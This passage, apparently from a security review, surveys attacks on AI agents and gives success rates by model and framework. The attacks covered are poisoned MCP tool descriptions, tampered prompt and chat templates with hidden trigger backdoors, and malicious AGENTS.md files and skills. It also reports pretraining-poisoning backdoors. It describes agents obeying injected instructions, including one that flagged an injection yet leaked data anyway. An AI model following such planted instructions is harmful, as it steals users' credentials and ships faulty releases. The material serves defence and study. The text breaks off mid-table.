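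These rates should be compared with chance, since a model choosing at random between two equally good tools would pick the attacker's half the time. Dai and colleagues ran a harder, more informative test in which the attacker's tool competed with three genuine tools that could do the job. Random choice would have picked the attacker's tool about 25% of the time, but it was chosen 75.88% of the time. When the attacker supplied three malicious tools, the rate rose to 95.03%.

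People did not find these descriptions especially suspicious. When participants ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), the finished ones averaged 4.00 and the genuine one averaged 4.03. A careful reader might well approve such a tool, since a description that warmly recommends its tool looks much like any other.

### Wrong decisions and commands

In the shop's pipeline, the variants would lead to different kinds of harm.

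| Variant | Example in the shop | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked call | The model runs a supposed security check with the repair tool before filing a bug | A command runs |
| Changed parameter | The model files the checkout bug under a project that nobody watches | A wrong decision, or an altered command if the value belongs to one |
| Imitated or overridden tool | The model gets its test results from a tool with the same name as the real one | A wrong decision based on a false reply |
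| Description changed after approval | Any of the above, weeks after the staff reviewed the tool | Depends on the new text |
| Preferred tool | The model files its bugs through the attacker's tracker | A wrong choice of tool, after which the attacker's code runs on its own server |

How much damage a hijacked call can do depends on the agent's other tools. If the shop's agent could only file bugs, it could not follow an instruction to run a command. It could still file the wrong bug or fail to file one. Like other false verdicts, such an error would leave little trace, and the large experiments on description poisoning have mostly not measured it.

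### MCPTox, the early measurement

Invariant Labs had demonstrated a few attacks on one program before Wang and colleagues released the first large benchmark for description poisoning in August 2025. They used language models to help write poisoned tools for 45 working MCP servers, which had 353 tools between them. They checked by hand that the harmful action was possible with the server's own tools. In every test, the model received the server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request.

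The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model requested the harmful action through a genuine tool. They recorded calls to the poisoned tool itself as failures because they were interested in attacks that leave no trace of the malicious server. This choice lowers the success rates, since such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. In real use, those calls would have reached the attacker, who could have exploited them.

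The final version of *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of test cases as 1,348, but its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the benchmark, use the larger total. The success rates are shares of the valid responses, so the discrepancy probably does not change them much.

The tests covered 20 model settings, including some models tested with reasoning mode both on and off. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%). Models hardly ever detected the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model carried on with the user's request. Wang and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to detect harmful content, but these attacks appear only as requests to read a file or send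 a message with a trusted tool.

MCPTox also tested instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in tools' replies. When moved into tool descriptions, these succeeded in 0.1% of cases on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. A reply is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, whereas a description sits among many others, so an instruction there probably needs to specify when the model should act on it. The InjecAgent instructions did not. Whatever the reason, a model's resistance to instructions in web pages or emails does not reliably predict its resistance to poisoned descriptions, so the shop would have to test for both.

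### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

MCPTox recorded the tool calls that a model requested, but the harmful calls did not have to take effect. It also did not establish whether the framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, offers any protection. Shaikh and Montaruli addressed both points in a study presented in November 2026. They tested 18 models in 12 set-ups (eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface used directly) and tried 45 attack scenarios on each combination. They ran the resulting 9,720 trials over three days in July 2026.

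Each trial included a malicious server, a planted secret, and a legitimate server with three file tools and two web request tools. Of the 45 scenarios, 26 put the malicious instruction in a tool's main description. The other 19 put it elsewhere, such as in input descriptions, annotations or tool replies.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 trials (22.9%), not counting another 505 that produced errors or could not run. Success could mean several things, and Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the successful trials into three tiers by the strength of the evidence.

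| Evidence | Trials | Share of successes | Share of valid trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent sent a harmful tool call, but no request reached the server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Most of the trials in the last row could not have gone any further. In 1,067 of them, the model put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which were dummies that recorded the call and sent nothing on. In another 290, the model read the file with the planted secret, which involves no network traffic. A real malicious server would have received the calls to the dummy tools, though some might have contained nothing worth stealing. So 2.8% is probably too low an estimate of how often a real attacker would obtain a secret, and 22.9% is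 too high.

The measurements seem solid. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and when they repeated all 9,720 trials, the overall rate moved by only 0.1 percentage points and 93.5% of the individual outcomes were the same. This suggests that an attack largely either works on a particular combination of model and framework or doesn't, so one that succeeds against a nightly pipeline will probably succeed again the next night. A success rate of 20% therefore does not mean that a given attack has a one-in-five chance each night.

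### What the framework contributes

The framework made little difference on average. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including OpenAI's interface with no framework, at 25.3%. A chi-squared test showed that differences of this size would be unremarkable if all nine were equally vulnerable (χ² = 3.30, 8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.91). Shaikh and Montaruli treat the result as descriptive because the trials share models and scenarios and so are not independent.

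Three frameworks fell outside the range. AG2 (4.6%) and Pydantic AI (16.6%) did better because of features that were not designed to defend against poisoned descriptions. The third, smolagents, did worse (34.4%). It presents tools to the model as Python objects and has the model write code to use them. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this sidesteps safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

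The averages hide large differences for some individual models. Across the nine similar set-ups, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 10.2 for the median model. A model tested in one framework may therefore not be equally safe in another, even though no framework in that group is safer overall.

### What the model contributes

The models differed far more than the frameworks did.

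| Maker | Models and attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
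| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5 followed the malicious instructions in 2 of 465 valid trials (0.4%). In some further trials, the provider's content filter stopped the exchange before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli counted these as errors and not as valid trials, so they do not lower the 0.4% rate.

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 trials (42%), citing the poisoned description. A year earlier, every model in MCPTox refused in less than 3% of trials. The two tests differ in many ways, but a gap this large suggests that at least some models have learned to recognise the attack.

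Recognising a prompt injection does not guarantee that a model will stop. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the malicious instructions in only ten trials, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A monitor that searched the model's messages for warnings would have found one in each of those four trials and might have classified the attack as handled. Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were among the most vulnerable models, complied and showed no sign of having noticed the injection.

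The language of the instruction mattered too. Instructions written in Chinese or German and presented as compliance rules succeeded in 66.0% of trials. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that models' safety training is weaker outside English. Instructions written in invisible characters failed in all 209 trials.

### Why the two sets of rates are not comparable

The drop from 36.5% in MCPTox to 22.9% in the later study is not clear evidence of progress, because the two averages cover different models and attacks and count success differently. MCPTox treated a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack, while many of the successes in the later study were such calls. Nearly half of the cases in MCPTox's breakdown tried to change a parameter, but the later study concentrated on leaks. Wang and colleagues tailored their attacks to each server, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli used the same 45 attacks on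 every server.

Shaikh and Montaruli counted calls that the agent sent, while MCPTox counted intended calls. Because of this difference, they suggest comparing the highest rate for a single model in each study, which was 49.7% in theirs and 72.8% in MCPTox. This removes the effect of averaging over different models, but none of the other differences between the studies.

DeepSeek-R1's results show how much the set-up matters. It was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, with a rate above 60%, but its rate in the later study was only 3.6%. It seems unlikely that the model became so much safer. It may have had trouble using tools in the later set-up, and so failed at the attacker's instructions as well as its ordinary tasks. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the models completed the same tasks without poisoning, so their data cannot settle this. The same doubt applies to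 Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model that appears to be safer than GPT-5.5. It applies much less to Claude Opus 4.8, whose many explicit refusals show that it understood the instructions in the description.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. *Weighing the Envelope* still cited this claim in November 2026.

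The best evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Turning on reasoning mode raised the attack success rate against the 8-billion-parameter model from 14% to 41.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one. But vulnerability did not keep rising with size. Li and colleagues give results for the MCPTox cases in which a poisoned tool poses as a background process. With reasoning on, the success rates in these cases were 20.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 45.1% for the 32-billion one and 32.5% for the 235-billion one.

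Comparisons across model families support the claim even less. Several of the models with rates above 60%, including o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, were small models and not the most capable available when Wang and colleagues tested them.

The later study contradicts the claim as a general rule. Anthropic's newer models had rates below 2%, while its older ones were above 12%. Mistral Large 3, however, was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor and also more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think the maker's investment in alignment training matters more than a model's size or age. Their explanation fits these results, but they did not measure investment, and they acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks.

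Capability may have two effects, which would reconcile the two studies. A weak model may ignore a poisoned description because it cannot follow a rule that involves several tools. A stronger model can follow the rule, so it is easier to exploit unless its developer has trained it to distrust such text. This would explain why reasoning made Qwen3 more vulnerable in 2025 and why the strongest Claude models did so well in 2026, though neither study tested the explanation directly.

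Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions may not help much against descriptions that merely recommend a tool. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the descriptions contained no obvious command to refuse, and GPT-5, one of the strongest models tested, chose the attacker's tool more often than any other.

### What the success rates leave out

The 45 scenarios came from published techniques and were the same for every model. A real attacker can try many wordings on a model before publishing a tool. Li and colleagues automated this with one model that rewrote the malicious instruction and others that scored each attempt. On the MCPTox cases they used, the success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 48.2% with the original wording to 84.2%, and against DeepSeek-V3 from 44.8% to 78.4%. Against Qwen3-8B without reasoning, it rose only from 4.3% to 7.4%. These are old models, but the results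 show that tests with fixed attacks can greatly understate a patient attacker's success rate.

Both large studies used single requests, so they did not test whether an attacker could build up influence over a long conversation. Shaikh and Montaruli also confirmed only leaks, so their rates do not cover corrupted data or service outages. A few of their scenarios tested less than their names suggest. In one about tools that a server adds while the agent is running, the tool description only claimed that this was happening. The twelve frameworks tested were chosen for their high download counts from roughly fifty that support MCP.

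The model rates are for the versions that providers served from 22 to 24 July 2026. Eight of the 18 model names did not refer to a dated version, so a team that requests one of them today may get a model with a different rate. Inspect Evals' *MCPTox*, a public version of the earlier benchmark, lets anyone run those attacks on newer models, but it includes no results for those models.

None of these experiments included the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) provides the closest evidence. It used automatically refined tool descriptions to change values in tool calls, and succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in more than 60% of trials on each of three benchmarks.

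## Tampered prompt templates, instruction files and skills

An organization's own staff normally write the prompt template, which defines the model's task, whereas tool descriptions come from outside. An attacker who can edit the template can add instructions without disguising them, because the template is where the model's instructions belong.

The shop might store the template in the same repository as the website's code, or in a hosted prompt library where staff can edit it in a browser. Each night the pipeline fetches the current version, and a templating program fills in the test summary. The pipeline then sends the completed prompt to the model's provider, using settings such as the model's name and the network address to send it to.

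An attacker can change the template's wording, which changes the task. Even if the wording is intact, the text inserted into a blank may contain a prompt injection, which the model may follow as though the staff had written it. The template language can also be exploited. Jinja, a widely used one, has conditions and loops, and its templates can reach Python functions that execute commands unless the program that processes them prevents it. The attacker's code then runs while the program fills in the blanks, before the model receives anything.

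These failures need separate remedies. Restricting the template language stops the code from running but still allows any sentence, and marking the test summary as untrusted doesn't protect against a false sentence in the shop's own instructions.

### One changed sentence

Suppose the shop's template has a rule that any failed checkout test blocks the release. An attacker adds an exception for tests that use discount codes, citing a known fault in the test environment. That night, the new version of the checkout has a bug that charges customers twice when they use two codes. The tests catch the bug, and the script reports the failures accurately, but the model applies the exception and ships the new version.

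Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would follow the exception, because it is in the operator's instructions. The exception also looks like a note that a real team might write, since many test suites contain a few tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the software, and someone has to tell the model which ones to ignore.

The altered template affects every decision until somebody corrects it, whereas a misleading line in a test log affects only one night's decisions. The website's code, packages and tests don't change, so reviewing them would not reveal the tampering. If the template is in the repository, the change appears in the project's history, where a colleague might question it. A hosted library may also keep a history, but an edit there can reach the pipeline without code review.

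### Shared prompt libraries

Teams often start from a template that somebody else has published. LangSmith, a platform for developing and testing programs that use language models, has a public hub where people share prompts and ready-made agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in the hub that the security company Noma Security had found and named AgentSmith. An attacker could publish an agent whose settings sent its requests through the attacker's server. Anyone who pressed "Try It" and entered a prompt would send that server the prompt, any attached files and possibly their OpenAI API key. Someone who copied the agent into their company's account would keep leaking data for as long as they used it.

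The wording of such an agent's prompt could be harmless, because the attack was in the network address. Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, deployed a fix on 6 November. Users who copy an agent with a custom server now get a warning. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes a statement in which LangChain stressed that the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts. However, those people had no easy way of knowing that the prompts were malicious.

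A 2026 security advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangSmith SDK*, describes a related problem in LangSmith's software kit, which programs use to fetch prompts automatically. A prompt from the hub contains settings and software objects, which the kit rebuilds on the user's machine. These can include a model's address, its parameters and, if the program allows it, references to secrets in the machine's environment. The advisory therefore recommends treating prompts as "executable configuration rather than plain text". The kit now blocks public prompts from other accounts unless the programmer explicitly allows them.

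This block would not protect the shop if it kept its release template in its own LangSmith account. An attacker with a leaked account key could replace the template, and the pipeline would fetch the new one without warning. Under the advisory, the customer is responsible for guarding the keys and reviewing prompts as carefully as code.

### Templates inside model files

Organisations that run an open model on their own machines depend on a second template, the chat template, which few of them read. It is a small program that arranges the conversation into the format the model learned in training, with markers for the system's, the user's and the assistant's text. It usually comes with the model and runs every time somebody uses the model. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Model makers typically release full-size weights, and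 volunteers produce and upload many of the compressed versions that people use.

The library llama-cpp-python, which runs open models from Python programs, processed the Jinja templates in model files without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run commands on the machine that loaded the file. Patrick Peng disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in May 2024, and version 0.2.72 of the library fixed it.

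Sandboxing does not stop a template from changing what the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added a condition of fewer than ten lines to ordinary templates. The altered template produces exactly the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains a chosen trigger phrase. When it does, the template adds a hidden instruction before that text, in the system text, to which the model gives the highest priority. The model's weights stay the same, and someone who tests the model without the phrase will find nothing unusual. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of backdoor, which also requires no retraining.

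Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families on factual questions, using clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to make plausible mistakes. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template was combined with the trigger, while either one alone made almost no difference. The wrong answers were fluent: when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had first planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

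The backdoor also worked on agents, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, agents performed the attacker's action in 68.9% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B often failed because it reached its output limit while reasoning or worked only on the user's task, so its lower rate does not show that it is safer. A defence that marks off outside text made no measurable difference because the hidden instruction was not in that text. On a second benchmark, a defensive prompt reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

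In a smaller demonstration closer to the shop's situation, Fogel and colleagues altered the template of a model running in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The trigger was a request to make an application ready for production, which programmers might well type. In five triggered trials, the agent did the work but also put a link to the attacker's script in the web page without mentioning it. If the shop ran its own open model, an attacker who knew the wording of its release template could choose a phrase from it as the trigger, and the shop would then set off the backdoor every night when it used the template.

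The researchers argue that models which follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit in this way, although they found only a correlation. The argument is more convincing for templates than for tool descriptions. A developer can train a model to disregard commands in a tool description, but the model has to follow its system text to be useful, and nothing in the prompt shows that the template added a sentence.

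Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, scanned the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded and raised no warning. Its scanners look for malware and unsafe file formats, and the template contained neither. In April 2026 the site held more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so reviewing every template might be feasible. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

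### Instruction files and settings

Coding agents also load text from the folder they are working in. According to *Agent Instruction Files* (2026), Codex reads AGENTS.md, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Cursor reads a folder of rules files. Teams use these files to explain, for example, how to run the tests or which style to follow. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) traces AGENTS.md to OpenAI and notes that the makers of many other agents adopted it voluntarily. The security company Prompt Security criticises the format for having no security model and no boundary between documentation and privileged instructions.

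Settings files often sit beside instruction files. An instruction file works only if the model follows it, but the editor or agent program applies a settings file directly, sometimes after asking the user once whether to trust the folder.

| File | What loads it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or Cursor's rules | The agent, which adds the text to the model's context | Give the model standing instructions |
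| Claude Code's settings file | The agent's program, when a session starts | Run a command, or send the model's traffic to another server |
| Visual Studio Code's tasks file | The editor, when someone opens the folder | Run a command |
| A package manager's configuration | The package manager, during installation | Run a command |

In March 2025, researchers disclosed the "Rules File Backdoor", an attack that hid instructions in a rules file for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using characters that editors do not display. In the demonstration, the assistant added an outside script to a web page without telling the user. A team that copied such a file from the internet would pass it on to everyone who later worked on the project. The invisible characters may be the least durable part of the attack, since instructions hidden this way failed in every trial when Shaikh and Montaruli tested them in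 2026. But an attacker can also write the instructions in visible text that few people read.

In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the repository of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon then shipped the code in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code. The code contained a prompt for the assistant's command-line agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the code from running, and it replaced the version. A month later, the Nx attackers succeeded in starting agents on their victims' machines.

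### The Miasma worm

In June 2026, the Miasma worm affected 121 code repositories, using settings and instruction files to spread. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one infected project, mantine-datatable, in which a change labelled as a routine dependency update added six files. One was a script that stole cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and uploaded them to public repositories. The other five served only to launch the script. Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of launcher, for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler.

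Depending on the launcher, a programmer could therefore trigger the theft by opening the project, starting an agent in it, installing its dependencies or running its tests. Most launchers did not depend on a language model's decisions. An exception was the Cursor rules file that Pillar Security, which had disclosed the Rules File Backdoor, lists among those in the infected repositories. Pillar also describes ChainDrop, a worm that uses Claude Code's settings to run its script whenever a session starts.

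A settings file can also do harm without running any command. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two unrelated files that made Claude Code send its requests through a third party's server instead of directly to Anthropic. The agent would appear to work normally while the server's operator read the prompts and source code. The operator could also change the replies, so a file like this could give an attacker much the same position as a compromised LiteLLM gateway.

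Git, the program that tracks changes to code, has its own configuration file. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven command-line agents that let this file run a command outside the agent's sandbox without the user's approval. Four had no fix when Manifold Security disclosed them in September. The attack works if the project arrives as a shared archive or on a USB stick, but not through an ordinary Git download, because Git does not copy the configuration file. The shop's pipeline would be exposed only if it received the project in one of those first two ways.

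### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an instruction file that could reach an agent without infecting a repository. The company reports that its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Nobody at the customer had put the file there or knew how it had arrived.

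The file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines and targeted Codex. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), it contained instructions for the agent to change its machine-wide settings, register an MCP server of the attacker's choosing and install the package. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Because the changed settings apply to every project on the computer, the attacker's command would run in every later Codex session.

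Forever's researchers suspect that a website delivered the file. They built a page that saved an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, which shows that this route works but not that the attacker used it. In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of the company's tests. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated machine.

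They also wrote a CLAUDE.md file to test Claude Code, which followed it about half the time. The file was disguised as a company notice about an internal gateway and instructed the agent to send its traffic to the researchers' server, which would have exposed the user's login token. Because the two files contained different instructions, this result does not show that Claude Code is half as vulnerable. Markovic reports that the researchers found Claude much harder to fool and had to use a quite different attack.

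Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are behaving as designed. That seems too strong, because an agent could ask the user before following an instruction file that came from the web, much as operating systems ask before running a downloaded program. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded publicly by 2 November.

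Packages on the shop's machine can write files, even though the machine does not browse the web at night. NVIDIA's AI Red Team showed that a malicious dependency could inject instructions into Codex through AGENTS.md. The team acknowledges that such an attacker can already run code. An instruction file would still be useful to the attacker because it could remain in the folder after the staff had removed the package.

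### Skills

A skill is a downloadable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. The shop might install one that explains how to diagnose failed browser tests. Skills combine the dangers of packages and prompts, because the agent can run the scripts and follow the text. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has the agent's full authority, so a malicious one can use any account the agent is logged in to.

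*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry SkillsMP accumulated more than 100,000 entries within several months of its launch. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, had 2,857 skills when Koi first scanned it and more than 10,700 by 16 February 2026. Koi's count of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824 over the same period.

The number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell from about 12% to under 8% because the marketplace grew even faster. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from another company, Bitdefender, which classed about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks as malicious. The companies may have examined different skills and defined "malicious" differently, so these percentages are only a rough guide to one young marketplace and not a reliable estimate for skills in general.

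A malicious skill can be hard to detect because its harmful part may be an ordinary sentence. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill that directed the agent to send API keys to an outside address, supposedly for maintenance, and not to mention this to the user. It had been active for nearly two months with no detections on VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

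The best-documented campaign of this kind took place in July 2026 on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account under the name Karli. On 2 July, Karli copied the whole public repository of Paperclip, an AI tool that comes with a set of skills, into a similarly named organisation. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, still identical to the originals. Karli poisoned them on 11 July, after they had begun to gain installs and rank well.

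The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. Karli put the attack in a separate installation guide, which the agent was to open only if it needed to set up Paperclip. The guide presented Karli's copy as the only supported version and included a command that downloaded and ran a credential stealer. Some skills referred the agent to another skill, which referred it to the guide. A person who read only the main file would have seen nothing dangerous. A scanner that checked each file for malicious code would also have found nothing, because the stealer was on Karli's server.

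Karli also published two malicious Python packages on PyPI that month, which stole the same kinds of credentials as the poisoned skills. Defenders spotted one package in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills remained available on the skill registry for about three weeks. The skills probably lasted longer because years of attacks have led to closer scrutiny of PyPI, and because an attack written as installation advice is harder to recognise.

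By the time Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August, the skills had more than 1.7 million installs between them. The figure says little about the number of victims:

- As with LiteLLM's downloads, the registry counts installs, not people.
- Zenity Labs added up the counters of several related skills. Some individual counters stood near 300,000, so if people usually installed the whole set, there were closer to 300,000 installations of it than 1.7 million.
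- Installing a skill did not run the stealer. The agent had to reach the installation guide and follow it, or the user had to run Karli's copy of Paperclip.
- Some installs date from before 11 July, when the skills were clean. These were probably a small part of the total, since a list of trending skills from that day showed only 46,600 installs for six of them.

Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials, but its researchers received a working stealer from Karli's server when they ran the skills in a contained environment.

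Malicious skills other than the Paperclip copies were also circulating. Zenity (2026) announced in August that it had found dozens in public registries, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the company also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them, but they could not remove the copies already on users' machines, where an agent may still load them.

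## Poisoned datasets and test data

A poisoned dataset can lead a model or a test to the wrong result even when every record is valid and every document is plausible. It does not need to contain code or instructions.

How poisoning happens depends on where the data enters the toolchain. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, which is called pretraining. They or their customers often fine-tune it afterwards by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Once the model is in use, a program may search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Teams also need data to test their software or evaluate a model.

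| Where the data enters | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages or other text that the developer collects | After training, often only when a trigger appears in the input | As long as anyone uses the model, unless later training removes it |
| Fine-tuning | Some of the examples, or the whole set if the attacker publishes the model | After fine-tuning, again often only with a trigger | As long as anyone uses that version of the model |
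| Retrieval | Documents in the collection | When a search returns one of them | Until someone removes the document |
| Testing and evaluation | The records that the tests use | During the test run | Until someone replaces the data, though a faulty release may already be out |

The shop buys access to its model, so it depends on the supplier to guard against poisoned training data. The shop chooses its own test data and any documents its agent looks up, such as old bug reports.

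### Test data that misses the bug

An attacker who controls the shop's test-data library may be able to hide the double-charging checkout by making orders with two discount codes rarer, without removing them all. Suppose the library generates n orders independently and each has probability p of triggering the bug. The chance that none of them triggers it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the tests find it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

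The following figures are an illustration with invented numbers, in which the shop generates 300 orders a night.

| Share of orders that trigger the bug (p) | Chance that 300 orders find it | Orders needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Every order is valid in all three cases, so a program that checks the records one by one would find nothing wrong. If 1% of real customers still use two codes and the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, it will overcharge about 20 people on the first day.

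Testing for longer has limited value. With p at 0.01%, a month of fresh orders would have a 59% chance of exposing the bug, but the release gate uses only the first night's results. Many teams also fix the random seed, the number that determines which records a generator produces, so that they can reproduce a failure. Extra runs then repeat the same 300 orders every night. A test written specifically for two codes would still catch the bug, since it doesn't depend on p, so the attack works best against combinations that nobody thought to test by hand.

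This attack is hypothetical. The incidents with faker, jqwik and LiteLLM did not involve skewed test data. But because a false verdict leaves so little trace, the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no one has tried it.

### Why 250 documents were enough

The evidence on poisoned training data is much better. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiments of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They implanted a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

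The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They measured perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

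Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have been 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, more than 20 times the share, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both models.

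Clean text dilutes the poison less than might be expected. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which would counteract the dilution. The trigger's rarity in clean text probably matters too, because the additional documents teach the model little about what should follow it. Some dilution does occur. In a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean data alone.

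The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in other settings as well. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Another backdoor made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to its success.

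General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training data without aiming for any particular behaviour. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the training objective changed smoothly with the share of poison, a would normally be 2, and halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn much of what they know from rare examples. General damage grows with the share of poison, so an attacker would need far more than 250 documents to make a large model worse at everything.

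### From gibberish to commands

A model that produces gibberish doesn't give the attacker control of a pipeline. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that work at a command line. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

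The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on the victim's machine without the attacker doing anything.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with a file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
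| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

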